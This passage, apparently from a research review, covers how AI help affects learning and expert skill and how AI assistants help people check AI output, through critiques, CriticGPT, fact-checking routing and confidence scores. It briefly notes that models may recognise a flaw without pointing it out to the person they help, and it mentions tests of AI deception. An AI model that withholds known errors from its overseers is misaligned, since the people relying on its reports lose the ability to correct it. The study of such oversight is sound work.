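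A more exact explanation is that an answer teaches when it shows the learner how to do the task. A rewritten letter shows all five principles and an outlined nodule shows where to look, but the number at the end of a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it. Lira and colleagues make this point too, and doubt that their result extends to mathematics or programming. Seeing how to do the task isn't enough, though. The engineers who delegated everything had complete, working code on their screens and still scored 39%. They had little reason to study it, because they could paste it in and move on. The lung-scan trainees could also have copied the AI's diagnosis, but they had a prize to win and still had to diagnose the scan.

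Timing may also matter. If help arrives before someone has thought about a problem, they may never form an idea of their own to compare it with. Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned more by trying first and using AI second. In the second lung-scan experiment, trainees who had AI while working on cases did better than those who had it only in the workshop, but they also saw more information and more cases, so timing may not be the reason. The workshop help also taught trainees something, even though it came before they had attempted any scans. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help built into mathematics practice in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right, but the evidence that it improved their results on a delayed test was weak.

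Most of these results can be explained by what the AI replaced. The fraction solvers without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, and the engineers without AI got error messages from their own code. Both groups learned by making mistakes and correcting them, which AI users could skip. The lung-scan trainees without AI apparently had no way to discover their mistakes, and the letter writers who practiced alone received only one suggestion for improvement. Their practice taught them little, so an AI that supplied good examples replaced little learning. If this explanation is right, AI harms beginners when practice without it comes with reliable correction, and helps them when it doesn't. But the pattern comes from a handful of trials that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it by varying the correction and the AI separately.

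In one possible arrangement, the learner makes every attempt and the AI only corrects. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of what the researchers measured, one of the largest effects in this literature. Fan cautions that such trials randomize the interface people use, not how they think while using it, so they don't establish why the practice worked.

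Differences between the models explain less of the variation in results than one might expect. Apart from *StudentBench*, most of these trials used models that newer ones have since surpassed. But the people solving fractions used GPT-5 and still did worse, while the undergraduates used the older GPT-4o and did better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference by model version, type of task or length of the program.

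The largest gap in the evidence is how long the effects last. Every clear loss among the engineers and the fraction solvers was measured within minutes, and might later fade or grow. The lung-scan gains were measured just as soon. Lira and colleagues tested people after a day and Contractor and Reyes after a week, and both found that the gains mostly lasted. Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils for two years, but the pupils kept using the program, so their scores don't show how much they would retain without it.

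## What AI help does to people who are already expert

AI help can weaken skills that experts already have. A doctor who has spent twenty years finding growths in the bowel may search less carefully once software starts pointing them out. This would be deskilling, which Bainbridge predicted for plant operators and which Anthropic's engineers had in mind when they described the "paradox of supervision". Experts also have less to learn from seeing an answer. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that when one company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, the least skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. But experts can also tell which parts of an AI's answer are worth learning from, and may get more out of the same tool than beginners do.

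Older technologies offer precedents for both losing and gaining skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes aviation as the best-established case of loss. Pilots who flew with automation largely kept their manual flying skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These last three abilities are closer to what an overseer of AI needs. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills, but those students were learners rather than experts, and they still had to decide what to calculate.

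### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates mean fewer later cancers and deaths. AI software can analyze the live video and draw a box around anything suspicious, which usually helps while the software is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that across 44 randomized trials, the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

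In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

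| Procedures without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Procedures that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the drop, doctors missed a patient with an adenoma in about one in 17 procedures.

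However, the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and they had no comparison group of doctors who went without it. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. Zhou also points out that the paper doesn't make clear why each later patient had a procedure without AI. If doctors tended to switch the software on for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

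Critics also point out that the two groups of patients differed. Women made up 62% of patients before AI was introduced and 55% after. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient characteristics they had measured, but an unmeasured difference could still explain it.

The other outcomes are harder to interpret. Adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate (21%), though the study was too small to rule out chance for that measure. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about 0.06 per procedure. They are so rare that the confidence interval runs from a loss of about half to a gain of about half. Margondai and colleagues doubt that skill was really lost because neither measure clearly declined,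 but these results are too imprecise to be strong evidence against a loss.

If the decline was real, it may also mean that some trials overstate the benefit of AI. The benefit in these trials is the detection rate with AI minus the rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether, in some of them, the doctors working without AI had already lost some skill by using it on other patients. That would lower the rate without AI and make the benefit look larger than it was. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining the design of each trial.

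### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The other seven were juniors who had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. This measure doesn't require laboratory analysis, but it is a less well-validated stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

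| Procedures that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while it was on. Afterwards, their odds of finding one were almost the same as before AI, once adjusted for differences such as those between patients (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). Their unadjusted detection rate was 36.3%, between its levels before and during AI use, but by then they were seeing older patients, who have more polyps, and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer. The experienced doctors' detection rate didn't clearly change in any phase.

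The experiment has three weaknesses. First, all the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of AI is mixed up with the effect of time. On average, the less experienced doctors' third phase came about 17 months after their first. Doctors at that stage might improve anyway, so a result of "no change" could hide a loss that ordinary learning made up for. Second, three of the seven less experienced doctors contributed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures to the third phase. Third, there were only 13 doctors, and their results varied widely. Of the six experienced doctors, three ended with lower rates than they began with and three with higher. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%.

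The Norwegian study could have missed a loss of about 5 percentage points among experienced doctors. For them, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio after AI runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish study found a loss of 6 points on a different measure, so the two studies don't contradict each other as sharply as their headlines suggest.

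They also tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so only the Norwegian study tested for a lasting effect. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors work without the software again. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI and so kept practicing their own skills. The AI didn't raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its warning sound disturbing.

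In a third, longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a single center for three years, during which half the examination rooms had AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 4,712 procedures, and the researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the study kept improving in their procedures without AI, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Chance would tend to pull the first group down towards the average, which makes their improvement more convincing. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

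One study found a loss during use, one found no clear change after use, and one found that the stronger doctors improved. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, grades the evidence on lost skill as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on designs open to other explanations.

### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) chose at random which experts got AI, which none of the colonoscopy studies did. They recruited 133 patent lawyers from 11 American firms that do patent work for Google. A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims that define what the patent protects. One careless word can narrow that protection. For three months, 90 of the lawyers had an unreleased Google tool that could rewrite passages, insert text and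 criticize a draft. The other 43 worked without an AI writing tool.

After roughly 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention, and those with the tool could use it. In a final task, all the lawyers worked without AI to correct a draft full of errors and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Two attorneys, drawn at random from six at a separate firm, scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI, according to Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper.

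With the tool, the quality of drafts rose by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90 days, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most. On the task without AI, lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations above similar lawyers who hadn't, while the juniors showed no average gain. Across all the lawyers, the difference was 0.32, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already understood the work could use the tool to improve their own skill.

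The evidence that seniors gained is stronger than the evidence that juniors gained nothing. Of the 91 lawyers who finished the task without AI, 24 were juniors, and only seven of those were in the comparison group. With groups this small, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors without the experiment detecting it. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 for the seniors, although statistical adjustment can narrow both.

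*Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Rodchenko, reports that the juniors had both more strong results and more weak ones than the comparison group. Perhaps some juniors learned from the tool and others let it do their work, but this again rests on 17 people. The trial's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to have lawyers correct flawed drafts in both rounds, but they did so only in the last, so no one can check whether individual juniors got better or worse.

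Park notes that an AI wrote the flawed draft the lawyers corrected, which makes this experiment unusually relevant to the oversight of AI. The final task therefore measured how well people judge AI output without help. Three months with the tool may have improved the seniors' legal judgment or taught them what mistakes to expect in AI-written patents. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either improvement would be useful to someone whose job is to check AI-written patents.

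Google ran and funded the study, supplied the tool and employed all of Autor's co-authors. The participating firms depend on Google for business. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that three months is too short to show what happens over a career. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the final task, but the rate was nearly the same in both groups (31% with AI and 33% without), so there is no obvious sign that dropping out distorted the comparison.

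### Players who study with a machine

Study and performance are easier to separate in games than in most jobs. Players can study with a program at home but must compete without it, and each game has a result.

Professional Go players have had programs stronger than any human since about 2017. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) took around 750,000 moves that professionals made before and after these programs became public, and compared them with the moves such a program rated best. The professionals' moves improved after the release, especially early in the game. They made fewer mistakes, and their worst mistakes were less serious. Younger players improved more than older ones. These players had mostly the program's moves and its estimates of who was winning, and had to work out the reasons themselves, unlike the grandmasters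 who have studied concepts extracted from inside the chess program AlphaZero.

Some of this improvement may come from memorization. Early positions recur from game to game, so a player can memorize the program's preferred replies, which the researchers would count as better moves. The players also learned from the same program that was used to judge their moves. Still, they lost none of their skill overall, and they made these moves on their own under competitive pressure.

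In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka studied an earlier case, chess players who trained with the computers of the 1970s and 1980s. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, summarizes the result as a gain of about 11 rating points a year. Under the Elo rating system, a player who gains 11 points on an equal opponent can expect to score about 51.6% against them instead of 50%, so one year's gain is small, but it accumulates. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, while the ratings of players at world-champion level stayed flat. The machines of that time played far below champion level, so the best players had little to learn from them. In Go, by contrast, the program was better than every professional.

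Yao looks for the same effect among elite programmers. Codeforces is a website where people practice programming problems and enter rated contests, and nothing effectively stops them from using AI. The finals of two international competitions, one for university teams and one for school students, are supervised in person and ban outside help. Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and identified those who had reached these finals.

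Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs that AI use would probably produce: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who had never reached the supervised finals, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT appeared improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Finalists showed no clear slowdown. Among university finalists who had started competing in the AI era, those who moved further towards the pattern before the contest were on higher-scoring teams, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

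Yao thinks some people practice with AI while others let AI do their practice for them. Qualifying rounds without AI filter out the second group, so more AI use among those who remain is a sign of better practice. But programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, so the finalists' result could simply mean that people who had improved scored higher. Yao tests this alternative and thinks it is unlikely to explain all the results, which include opposite associations in the two groups. The data also can't show whether a supervised contest makes people practice properly or only selects those who would have done so anyway.

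### Study with correction and everyday use

The clearest gains came when experts studied with AI and then had to perform without it, and the most worrying loss came when AI became part of routine work. One difference is whether experts find out about their mistakes. After losing a game, a Go player can see what the program would have played and how much worse their own move was, but a doctor whose software marks a growth on the screen may never learn whether they would have noticed it. Zhou describes eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the video when the software was on, which would fit a habit of waiting for the software to mark growths.

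Practice without AI may not be enough to prevent this loss of skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators should regularly control the process by hand. The Polish doctors did something similar, each performing an average of 34 procedures without AI in the three months after it was introduced, but their detection rate was still lower than before. In an unaided colonoscopy, nobody tells the doctor about adenomas they missed. If the decline was real, regular practice without correction did not protect their skill, at least while they were using AI the rest of the time.

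In the patent experiment, senior lawyers used AI in their ordinary jobs and still improved, so the results don't divide simply between study and work. Customer-support staff who had been using an AI assistant also kept some benefit when it broke down, handling chats faster than they had before it was introduced, according to a study that Yao cites. The effect may depend on whether people still exercise the skill while using the tool. Lawyers who work with AI-written passages have to read them critically, and the final task tested critical reading. Colonoscopy software, by contrast, takes over some of the searching, which is the skill the Polish study measured. If researchers had tested the lawyers on drafting a patent without AI, they might have found a decline. This explanation is consistent with the results, but no experiment has compared, in the same people, the skills they still exercise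 with those the tool takes over.

Experts may also have little reason to keep practicing on any particular day. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that when an AI's advice is usually right, following it is the sensible choice in each case, but doing so removes the practice that builds expertise. Go professionals don't face this problem, because their next tournament will expose any loss of skill. A hospital or software company that wants the same protection has to test its staff without AI and tell them what they missed.

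### Recognizing what an AI wrote

Experience with AI can also teach people to recognize its writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to decide whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong on only one article. These five had no special training, but they outperformed most automatic detectors and still did well when the researchers had instructed the AI to disguise its style.

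The frequent users explained their decisions by pointing to words that chatbots overuse and to how formal, original and clear the writing was. They seem to have learned this skill through ordinary use, without anyone correcting them, which makes it an exception to the pattern in games. But the researchers didn't assign people to use chatbots, and someone who readily notices prose style may both write more with AI and recognize AI text more easily. AI models have also improved since the study, so the same signs may not work on newer text.

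An overseer usually knows already that an AI wrote something, but still has to find any errors in it. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

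## Assistants that help a person check an answer

A second AI can help an overseer find errors by looking up sources, pointing to a suspicious passage or giving a verdict on the whole answer. Most of these methods make people more accurate when the second AI is right, but their effects differ more when it is wrong.

### What an assistant can show

Jain and colleagues compared many forms of help in a Google DeepMind study, which includes a sample report from their fact-checking assistant. In the report, the assistant splits a sentence into two claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that they contain a significant share of the vitamin C a person needs each day.

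The report includes the assistant's web searches and the pages they returned, so a reviewer can see where the assistant looked and continue from there. But there is a lot to read, and a badly worded search may return only pages that support the claim.

An assistant can keep the evidence short by quoting a few passages from its search results, and a program checks that each quote appears there word for word. In one example, one source puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg of vitamin C, and another gives the content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. A third describes the amount as highly variable, generally from 5 to 50 mg. A reviewer can compare these figures and reach a conclusion. The quotes can still mislead, because the assistant may have missed a better source or picked an unreliable one.

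The assistant's reasoning connects the quotes to the claims, which saves the reviewer time. In the sample, the assistant compares 58.8 mg with a daily need of 40 mg and concludes that strawberries are a good source. It leaves out the range of 5 to 50 mg, although at 5 mg, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of that need. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would not know that the sources conflict.

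A verdict, such as "accurate", is quick to use, and following it helps reviewers judge better if the assistant is usually more reliable than they are. But it gives them nothing to check. A confidence score (95% in the sample) can direct attention to the verdicts most likely to be wrong, but only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise the score draws attention away from the assistant's mistakes.

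A critique is a list of faults in the answer. It helps because confirming that a line of code contains a bug is usually easier than finding the bug. But the assistant may invent a fault, or its list of small faults may distract the reviewer from a serious one that it missed.

### Critiques written by AI

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid labelers to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques. Those with the critiques found about 50% more faults.

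The labelers might have accepted bad suggestions, so Saunders and colleagues tested them on misleading summaries that people had written, each with a deliberate flaw. Labelers with AI critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The people who wrote the summaries judged a similar share of the labelers' criticisms to be valid (71% with help, 73% without). But labelers with help made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

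The same model wrote the critiques and some of the summaries, so it sometimes had to find its own mistakes. Larger models found their own mistakes more often, even though their answers were harder to fault. However, models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at pointing out the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. A model may therefore have information about a mistake that it doesn't give to the person it is helping.

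In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. To get bugs at known locations, they had contractors insert subtle ones, preferably ones that an existing AI critic had missed at least once in three tries. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help. Those contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

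CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewers found that the critique had identified a serious problem. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had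 flagged. In about three-quarters of the flagged answers, the reviewers did not find a problem that serious.

Newer models are still poor critics of some kinds of work. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of research proposals that differed only in one planted flaw. The models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. They also preferred proposals that were specific, open about their procedures and conventional, even when the flaw was in those features. A human reviewer could easily find the same features reassuring.

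AI critiques may be most useful where people tend not to look. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, describes one research paper in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the flaws the humans found concerned the design of the experiments. The AI found more problems with how widely the results applied, which the humans mostly neglected. This is a single paper, but a reviewer who read both lists would have learned of nearly twice as many flaws as either list contained.

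### What the average experiment shows

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly older systems that classified or predicted. According to the team's 2026 update, people with AI in those experiments outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The same pattern appeared in the update, even though almost all of its studies were new and involved generative AI.

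The 2024 analysis also found that a person and an AI together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On average, it found losses in tasks that called for a decision, which include most kinds of checking, and gains in tasks that called for creating something. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the overall loss was not clear when only experiments from 2022 and 2023 were counted.

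Adding explanations or confidence scores made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest that this may be because participants typically didn't find out when the AI was wrong, so they had little chance to learn when to doubt it. They found that only ten of the analysis's 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

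Berger and colleagues compared the experiments by whether they gave such feedback. When people saw AI explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss. Explanations may therefore help people who can test them against the right answers and mislead people who can't. But no experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. The 2026 update further complicates this interpretation, because in it explanations were associated with larger improvements over unaided people.

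### Sending the uncertain cases to people

If people add most where they are better than the AI, one approach is to give them only those cases. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. Sophie Bridgers, who co-led the study, explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that fact-checking is already hard for people but has more objective answers than judgments of quality do.

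The AI fact-checker was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model with extra training on checks that people had written out step by step. For each sentence, the researchers ran it 50 times, discarded badly formatted results (leaving about 33) and took the most common verdict. Its confidence, from 50% to 100%, was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

This AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 online workers judged the sentences without its help and were individually right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix.

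The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and used the human vote otherwise. This procedure, called routing or confidence-based hybridization, sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people, or about one in seven. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Using the human vote for them raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 1.6 points (280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5)). This meets the standard for complementarity.

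The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably made the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new ones. Routing also means that nobody checks the errors the AI makes with higher confidence. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people judged, so more than half would go unchecked.

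### Ten ways to show the same check

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people judge the uncertain sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's report, ranging from the search results alone to the whole report, including the confidence score. The last group saw two full reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This is a one-turn debate, in which neither side can answer the other.

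| What raters saw | All 280 uncertain sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

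These figures are the average accuracy of individual raters. A figure caption in the paper gives the unaided average as 69.3%, but the two unaided figures for right and wrong cases are consistent with an average of 67.3%. The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts followed the AI very often. They did better than any other group when it was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this over-reliance. Raters who saw the verdict and the score without any evidence also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

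Quoted evidence was the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. This is probably because the AI sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it, and a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. The verdicts on these 280 sentences were also little better than guesses, so raters lost little by not seeing them. Jain and colleagues caution that they sorted cases by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotes were sound, so they can't say what happens when the evidence is misleading.

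Selecting the evidence for raters seems to matter too. Search results alone produced no clear benefit, and raters took longer with them than with any other form of help. The raters who saw two opposing reports may also have stopped trying to work through the material. Their display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

The statistical case that showing evidence helps is weaker than the table suggests. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% has a p-value of 0.023, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2.3% of the time. But the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group, so even if none of them had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would have a p-value that low. Evidence also did not clearly outperform most of the other displays, including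 the one with reasoning and verdicts.

Jain and colleagues ran a further round with 264 people to test how accurate a vote among raters with evidence would be. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters from the first wave voted. However, anyone who had taken part before could join this round, so the researchers acknowledge that some of the two-point difference may have come from experience rather than the evidence.

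### The third wave

Jain and colleagues later tested whether help still worked for more practiced raters, using four larger groups that ran at the same time and averaged 471 people each. One group had no help, one saw search results and evidence, one saw the full report with the confidence score, and one saw the full report without it. Together, the people in each group judged all 1,918 sentences.

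Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, and evidence no longer made a clear difference. Raters who saw the full report with verdicts and confidence did worse than unaided raters, at 70.0%. The AI had not changed and was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could lower the raters' accuracy more now that their own judgment had improved.

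The third wave also gives a fairer measure of what evidence adds to routing, because all the groups came from the same experienced pool. Routing reached 90.3% with the votes of unaided raters and 90.5% with the votes of raters who saw evidence. Routing still beat the AI alone, but nearly all of the gain came from having people judge the uncertain cases, not from showing them evidence.

The reason the raters improved is less clear. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to the raters' practice, both in the study and in fact-checking work for other teams. But the third wave had no comparison group of newcomers, and the study had no group that practiced entirely without AI. Raters who had seen evidence in earlier rounds may have learned from it how to check a sentence, which would be a lasting effect of AI help. Less able raters may also have stopped taking part.

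Another possibility is that raters remembered sentences they had seen before, since the researchers used the same ones throughout. The paper's averages suggest that this had a small effect. A rater who joined all three earlier rounds would have judged about 99 sentences. If the researchers assigned sentences at random, only one or two of the next 28 would have been repeats. Getting every repeat right would add little more than one point to the rater's accuracy, compared with the actual improvement of 7.6 points. Repeats were more common among the 280 uncertain sentences, where perfect memory could explain up to about four of the seven points gained, but only if raters had somehow learned the right answers in the meantime.

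Whatever the cause, a form of help that improved people's judgment in one round did not improve it in a later round. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target" and that designers will have to keep adapting the help to the people who use it. An organization that finds an assistant helps new staff cannot assume it will still help them a year later.

### Routing and assistance on other tasks

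Routing depends on a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong. The DeepMind study had such a score, but later studies of other tasks found much weaker signals. Shi and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. The result was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for agreement among human raters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that every measure of the model's confidence scored close to 50% on tests of deception.

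Better calibration doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to decide which answers to send to a person. This helps explain why the routing rules in these two studies gained almost nothing on average. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was also about 19 points more accurate than people, so the best rules used its answer for 93% to 99% of questions.

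Both studies also tested versions of the candidate answers and the divided task described earlier. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence in each, to discourage raters from deferring to the AI. Even so, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters seldom chose the right one. On a test of whether a model was lying, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate in these cases picked the right one, which is worse than chance. Raters apparently found the AI's preferred wrong answers convincing too.

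Dividing a question into parts works only if the AI divides it sensibly and identifies which parts it can't answer. Shi and colleagues found that, on a test of cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters mostly reviewed the AI's answers instead of supplying their own.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a method in which an AI divides a question into parts to help raters judge it. The method did not improve raters' accuracy on the deception tests, because the AI divided up the wrong question. When an assistant in a conversation discussed gardening, for example, the AI produced parts about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, which divide more naturally, although the researchers tested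 it on a small set of questions.

Results also varied by subject. In Shi and colleagues' study, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. On a test of factual questions, however, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points, possibly because the assistant, unlike DeepMind's, could not search the web.

Help can also interfere with routing. Raters who worked on divided questions reported higher confidence, so a rule that chose the more confident answer, the person's or the AI's, chose the person's more often. The combined result was half a point less accurate than with unaided raters, though this difference could be due to chance. Help and routing are still worth testing together, because help that raises people's confidence more than their accuracy will make the rule choose their answers too often.

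### Asking for a judgment first

Designers can also change when the advice appears. In *To trust or to think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", designs that slow people down before they accept advice. One requires people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Jain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such designs can reduce over-reliance.

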